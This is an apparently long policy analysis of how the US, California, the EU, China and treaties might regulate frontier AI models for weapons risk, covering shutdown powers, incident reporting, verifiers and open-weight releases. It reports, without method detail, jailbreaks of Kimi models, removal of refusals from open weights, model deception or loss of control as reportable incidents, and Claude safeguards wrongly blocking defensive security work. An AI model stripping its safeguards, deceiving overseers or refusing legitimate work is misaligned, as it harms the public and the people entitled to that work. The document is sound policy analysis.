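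Lists don't cover new compounds. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added a family of nerve agents to its schedules in 2019, the year after attackers used one in England. The convention had always banned using such chemicals as weapons, but declarations and routine inspections depend on the schedules. The researcher who used Claude to redesign toxins was also working on new compounds.

A government that wants a weapon can make its own DNA, run its own chemical plants and exempt both from its own rules. Export controls can delay a state programme, and intelligence agencies may find out what it is doing. After any release, the outcome depends on how quickly doctors recognise the disease or poison and how well hospitals can treat it. For that reason, Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

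## What could Washington and the states add?

The United States has no law designed to keep a dangerous AI model off the market, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most capable models offline for almost three weeks. Bills in Congress and a plan from California's governor would give officials an explicit power to halt a model, require independent checks on weapons risk and widen the duty to report incidents. None had become law by early December.

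### What the president has already tried

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

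The order cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its text states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, although Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The order also does not mention biological or chemical weapons. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

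The administration had not published the voluntary framework by 9 September, when 28 organisations, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some details might have to stay secret but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could help those companies shape the rules and entrench their own models.

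On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger tool. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

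The government was concerned about hacking, not biology. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

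The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the law or the regulation to restrict every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a model a prompt and gets a reply.

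An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the letter no longer applies, so a court may see little reason to rule on it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global (2026)).

Export law is poorly suited to domestic weapons risk. The June letter affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving an American who wanted help with a weapon.

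Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that mentions biosecurity and chemical threats. They promised four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not say who the auditors would be or how they would test.

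Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a signatory that misled the public by falsely claiming to keep its promises. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

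### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, after releasing a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, and the company confirmed it.

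California published its plan in November in a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered it in September and convened four outside experts to advise on it. The plan is not binding, and most of it would need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
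|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Stolen weights, loss of control, some deception by models, catastrophic harm; large developers also report catastrophic risks | Major safety incidents | More kinds of incident than now, with 48 hours to report critical ones |
| Who checks weapons risk | Federally licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | State-licensed verifiers |
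| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials, subject to court review |
| What happens to state law | States could not add duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Overrides some state laws in the same three areas | Stricter state law |

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington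 block?*.

### Reports before anyone is hurt

The FRONTIER Act would close the clearest gap in the state reporting laws, which require developers to report stolen model weights only after someone has been injured. The federal bill would require them to report unauthorised access to the weights, or loss of control of a model, even if no one had been injured.

The bill would also go further than the states on weapons advice by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks as well as actual harm, even if the risk came from a model they used only internally (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). It defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A weapons risk counts only if the model provides "assistance that is not publicly available" (U.S. House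 of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

A large developer might have to tell the Commerce Department if its model gave someone usable instructions for spreading a pathogen, even if nobody acted on them. The duty would depend on whether the failure made an attack with more than 50 victims foreseeable. A company could argue that one bad answer did not make such an attack foreseeable, so the department's rules should explain when a broken biology filter must be reported. A developer would still not have to report requests that its model refused.

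"Large" developers are those that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day they broke the reporting rules, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train a frontier model would report incidents but not risks. The bill would not cover most biological AI models, because it applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

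California's experts want the state to shorten its incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would do little for weapons cases unless the state also required reports before anyone is injured. The recommendation to expand incident reporting gives legislators a chance to make both changes.

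### Who would judge the weapons risk?

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still set their own risk thresholds and assess their models against them. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The verifier would see unredacted records and decide whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

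"Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, so the model could pass if its medical research was likely to save more than 100 lives a year. Nobody can estimate either number with much confidence. The test could also excuse a developer that left out a cheap safeguard, as long as its model was useful enough. Verifiers should also ask whether the developer could have reduced the risk further without losing much of the benefit.

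The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix. Expert panels on particular risks could advise the department about licences. Verifiers could subcontract specialised tests, so a biosecurity laboratory could do the biological ones, although the bill does not require this.

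Verifiers would still depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Companies could not pay extra for a favorable result, but evaluators might still hope to be hired again. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. Of these approaches, assignment most directly addresses the pressure Saurous described.

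Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government run the tests instead of private auditors. The Energy Department is a sensible choice for CBRN weapons. It includes the agency that oversees the nuclear stockpile, whose specialists have helped Anthropic build a classifier, and Los Alamos, which has worked with OpenAI on biology. But requiring tests before every release could delay useful models if the department had too few testers. Congress could reduce that risk by having the government test for nuclear and biological capability and licensed verifiers check the rest.

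### How a halt would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary use a multistep process to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. This order lasts up to 45 days.
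3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million if it ignored a 90-day order for the full period. Wilful violations would be crimes.

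Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop the model, the department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The government would not have to wait for the harm to occur, but it would have to show that harm on this scale was coming, and such evidence may be hard to find before an attack. None of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

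The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. As Politico describes the draft, a court could not halt a model for helping people make a nerve agent or a nuclear device, regardless of the death toll. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Congress should not copy Anthropic's list, because it leaves out much of what people are known to ask chatbots about.

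The word "imminent" could cause problems in both proposals, as it can in companies' rules on calling the police, because a biological weapon may take months to make. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before an attack. On that reading, the Secretary could act as soon as a biology filter was known to be broken. A judge might read Anthropic's draft more strictly and ask when the attack would happen. Either text would be clearer if it required the danger to exist now, even if the harm would come later.

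California's version would let state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would stay in effect while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for an injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what went wrong.

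### Should officials be able to block a model?

The Trump administration has acted as if existing authority is enough. Its June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the vice chair of the White House AI task force has pointed to product-liability law as a way to hold developers accountable. The Commerce Department also showed in June that it could get a model withdrawn within hours.

The events of June are better evidence for a new law than against one. The department relied on a contested reading of export rules, gave no public reasons at first, and withdrew the models from Americans whom those rules were not meant to restrict. Product liability works after an injury, which is too late for a mass-casualty weapon. Even Anthropic, whose models were withdrawn, said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent,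 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also supports a power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

A more serious objection is that officials will often have to decide on weak evidence. Participants in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the project took four people more than a year, but the FRONTIER Act's orders last 45 or 90 days. An official worried about a new model would probably have written tests, a few expert opinions and perhaps some alarming conversations. These can show that a filter is broken but not how many people will die as a result. An overly cautious official could take a valuable tool away from hospitals and laboratories, and one with a grudge could use the uncertainty to punish a company.

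Anthropic's requirement to go to court first protects companies best against such misuse, but it takes time, and a judge would know less about virology than the department's advisers. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better for weapons because the Secretary can act quickly but has to defend the decision soon afterwards. A short provisional order is also easier to justify on limited evidence than a long one.

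Officials would also rarely need to shut down a model completely. The government could require a developer to block most biology questions while it repaired its filter, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. Vetted scientists might keep their access. The FRONTIER Act allows such restrictions, and California's least-restrictive rule would favour them.

The worry that companies will write their own rules is strongest for Anthropic's draft, since the company would have to obey the resulting rules. The draft's casualty and damage figures match California's existing law and the FRONTIER Act, so they are not good evidence of self-dealing. The court requirement and the shorter list of weapons are more suspicious, because both would make a halt less likely. The FRONTIER Act would likewise stop other federal bodies from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary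 could still act alone. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible". Legislators can use the company's technical knowledge and still decide for themselves whether to require a court's involvement and which weapons to list.

### Would stricter state laws survive?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Emergency shutdowns are not among the three areas, so California could argue that its proposed shutdown power would survive, even if its plans for auditors and a 48-hour deadline did not.

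On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of how companies use AI to build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November.

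Technology companies would prefer one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Using its own assumptions, his group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The argument about small businesses is weak here because few of them will ever train a model with 10^26 operations.

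Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He criticised a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The June draft included such a freeze, but the summary of the July bill gives no end date for the bill's limits on the states.

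A federal floor is hard to apply when one law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not count the theft of model weights as one until someone is hurt. If a federal law allowed more time but covered every theft, officials could disagree about which law was more protective. Congress could avoid this dispute by having the laws compared one duty at a time. Developers would then have to report every theft within 72 hours.

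The executive branch has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, says that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this.

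### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, when unfinished bills expire. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and investigate incidents. One of its chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of the AI Incident Reporting Act.

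These majorities are too small to pass a law that Republicans and the president oppose. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes when Politico reported on them, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A stronger bill with no Republican support could pass the House but fail in the Senate. Thune will also lose control of the Senate's agenda, which makes the future of his bill with Cruz and Klobuchar less certain.

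California could move sooner. Its legislators were due back on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom has already signed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A law allowing the state to shut down a model will be harder to pass, and companies would probably challenge it in court. But some of the largest developers are based in California, so a state order could take a model away from users across the country, much as the Commerce Department's letter did in June.

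## Do the rules reach open-weight models and foreign developers?

The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline in June by writing to the company. It couldn't withdraw an open-weight model this way, because people who have downloaded the model can keep running their own copies. User reports, logs and customer checks also stop working once the model is on someone else's machine. Governments can still act before a developer publishes the weights, but American and European officials have little power over the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open-weight models.

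### What developers lose when people download a model

Anthropic could find the scientists behind disguised accounts partly because its models run on a system it oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. If the scientists had run a downloaded model on a university computer, the model's developer would have had no flagged conversations to read and no accounts to ban, and might have first learned of an attack from the police.

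Users can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Developers train a model to refuse weapons questions by changing its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version that no longer refuses. The hosting site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for such versions, though many are presumably small or near-duplicates.

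Open-weight models tend to refuse less even before anyone alters them. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, examined a leading Chinese open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it didn't remove the model's refusals before testing.

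These tests measure whether a model will answer, not whether the answer is right. CAISI did not check the accuracy of GLM-5.2's biology answers. Mindgard got two of Moonshot AI's Kimi models to discuss biological weapons but did not establish whether the information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

Existing laws also set computing thresholds that some capable models fall below. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is little more than half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and about a seventeenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Epoch still rates the model nearly as capable as GPT-5, which by a rougher estimate took more than ten times as much computing. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold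 as posing systemic risk if the model is equally capable, but California's SB 53 gives officials no similar power.

Z.ai would not face California's fines for now, even if it trained a much larger model. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Z.ai had $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it will exceed $500 million in 2028.

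### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if a closed model's safeguards work, an attacker may only have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that wait at four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

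Other estimates of the lag are longer. A science newsletter, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, cautions that Epoch's figure uses a generous definition of catching up. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level with a US model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

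The lag also varies by subject. In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. But in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took only a day to overtake Claude Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

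The evidence for biology is mixed. Open models may lag further behind closed ones in this field because good biological data is scarce, and a company that pays for its own experiments can keep the results to itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary systems. Closed models were also still improving in April 2026, when SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every other model it had tested on virology troubleshooting.

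On some biology tests, however, open models have almost caught up. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge relevant to biological risk. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A near-tie on one test may only mean that the test no longer separates good models, but the non-profit SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

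SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses Epoch's method, so researchers should be able to measure the lag in biology directly. Until they do, four to eight months is a reasonable guess, though there is a real chance the lag is shorter or longer.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" in biology in July 2025. Even with an eight-month lag, an open model with similar abilities and removable safeguards would have been available by about March 2026. This is less alarming than a "High" rating may sound, because the rating was a precaution and Active Site's trial found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period. The closed models of late 2026 are a greater concern because Anthropic is no longer sure how much its own could help experts. Open models may match those closed models sometime in 2027.

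### Testing and delay

Testers of an open-weight model should assume that attackers will strip out its safeguards and train it further, and should do both themselves before the developer decides whether to publish it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, calls for special care with open weights because nobody can revoke them or control who uses them. It proposes limiting every model's ability to evade DNA-order screening, and offering some other laboratory-related skills only to users with the right level of access.

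Outside testers may get very little time to assess a model before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes assessed the model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that their results came out four days before the planned release and that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive hacking. The assessment focused on hacking, not biology, and neither institute could order Moonshot to wait.

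In August, Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, and Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

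A two-week delay may be enough to fix some software flaws, but it is far too short to develop a vaccine or replace old DNA synthesizers. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, a staged release would work better. The developer could offer the model only on its own servers for several months, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights if the results are reassuring. Competitors that publish sooner would gain users, so few companies are likely to stage their releases without a rule that applies to all of them.

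### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer could also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched the training text for keywords linked to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents passed this check, and one version of the filter discarded the rest. In another version, for the final phase of training, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

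The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one format, with no noticeable loss of ability outside biology. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing scientific material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant to this training, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This matters most for open weights, because the protection does not depend on a refusal that a user can remove.

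The experiments leave several doubts:

- The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, and not whether a model could help someone carry out a project.
- Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that size might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.
- The attempt to retrain the models took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a well-funded group could go much further.
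- Filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, for example through a search tool.

A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with the last problem. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reply that someone who can find those documents could read them directly, so the model might add little. That is fair for a trained biologist, but a novice might still benefit from a model that explains the documents.

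For biological AI models, whether leaving out data works against determined users is also unclear, according to Wei (2025).

Filtering could help with closed models too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and connect its model to that database only for trusted users. Anyone who stole the weights would then get a model without the most dangerous knowledge.

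Several large developers have said they filter training data, but as of 2025 none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filter worked. A modest first step would be to require developers to disclose this for any open release. They could give the full list of filter keywords to a government testing institute, since publishing it might point attackers to the most useful topics.

### Could hosting services do the checking?

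Some open-weight models are too large to run on most users' own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed. An ordinary computer has a small fraction of that, so most people who want to use the model must rent powerful machines or pay a company to run it for them.

A company that runs an open model for customers can filter requests, keep logs and report users, just as OpenAI can. Laws written for frontier developers don't cover this company because it did not train the model. Legislators could cover it by applying a weapons-reporting duty to anyone who offers a sufficiently capable model as a service, whoever built it. Companies that only rent out computers would find this duty harder to meet, since they would have to inspect private workloads to know what a customer was asking a model.

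Sites that distribute weights could remove versions advertised as no longer refusing harmful requests, or verify who downloads the most capable models. Either step would inconvenience casual users but would not stop anyone who could get the same file from another site, possibly in another country. Smaller models are also becoming more capable, and a person who runs one at home will face no controls, such as DNA screening, until they try to obtain materials.

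### The case for open release

Open weights let outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies how they work, partly because their developers disclose too little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published the models they trained on filtered data, so others can test their results by attacking the models.

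Defenders also use open models when closed ones refuse to help. When Hugging Face tried to use advanced Claude models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit, so the company turned to open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' (CBS News). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, so both sides have money at stake.

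The companies' argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, but one who designs a vaccine must still test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Open models are still valuable to biologists, especially those who cannot pass a company's vetting or are not allowed to send patients' data to its servers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that suppressing capability indiscriminately would sacrifice work on vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance that is itself a form of biosecurity.

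A ban on open weights would therefore do too much harm. A better rule would restrict the publication of a model's weights only when tests show that the model could substantially help someone make a CBRN weapon once its safeguards are removed. Most open models would presumably pass, and a developer whose model failed could still offer it on its own servers or retrain it on filtered data.

### China and the United Kingdom

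A rule like that would achieve little if China did not adopt something similar. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not mention chemical or biological weapons. They largely do not cover a company that publishes weights for people to run abroad.

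China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI could help non-experts design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It tells developers to exclude sensitive data in those fields from training, which is similar to the approach tested in the Deep Ignorance experiments. But the framework is voluntary and sets no test for whether a developer has removed enough data.

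Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own thresholds. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results on safeguard tests for GLM-5.2.

China's government has so far encouraged open release. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though his speech also included warnings about AI, according to The Wire China. Open models bring Chinese companies users around the world, so the government would give up a commercial advantage by restricting them. But it also has reason to fear a pathogen that anyone could make with a Chinese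 model, since an epidemic would reach China too.

The United Kingdom has strong testers of AI models but no law on frontier AI. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon but, like its American counterpart, does not require AI companies to do any testing. The AI Security Institute can publish a warning about a model, as it did with Kimi K3, but cannot make a developer hand over a model or postpone a release.

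The EU's AI Act reaches further on paper, because it covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But an order to withdraw a Chinese model would not delete copies people had already downloaded, and collecting a fine from a company with no European assets could be difficult.

Talks between governments might work earlier, before a model is released. The United States and China announced a channel on AI in September 2026. The two governments could use it to warn each other that a forthcoming open-weight model had failed a biological test, though the channel does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything. Officials would have to share some evidence to be persuasive, and each side may suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to hold back a competitor. Agreeing in advance on a common test, with each country testing its own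 models, would reduce that suspicion.

### Could existing treaties carry duties for developers?

The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government could cite that duty to justify regulating AI developers. But the Convention's ban does not cover general-purpose models, because they are not weapons, agents or toxins. Members could agree at a review conference that preventing biological weapons now includes testing powerful models. These conferences work by consensus, so one member's objection could block such an agreement.

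The Convention also has no inspectors. Negotiations on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025, President Trump proposed at the United Nations to use AI to help verify compliance with the Convention, which would not put duties on AI developers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats it as an open question whether anyone can verify what an AI model or a biological design can do, since digital files are far harder to account for than the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track.

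Security Council Resolution 1540 fits AI developers somewhat better. The Council adopted it in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and it binds every UN member. States must outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire these weapons, as well as any assistance with those attempts. They must also control "related materials", which include technology that could be used to design or produce the weapons, if a relevant treaty or national control list covers it.

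A country could therefore add models above a set level of weapons capability to its national control list and treat their release as falling under Resolution 1540. The resolution does not require any country to do so, and a model that one government lists may remain uncontrolled elsewhere. The committee that oversees the resolution relies mainly on governments' own reports and cannot inspect or punish companies. It could still ask governments to explain how they test open-weight models before release and offer help to countries that have no testers. Making that a binding duty would take a new resolution, which the United States, China or Russia could veto.
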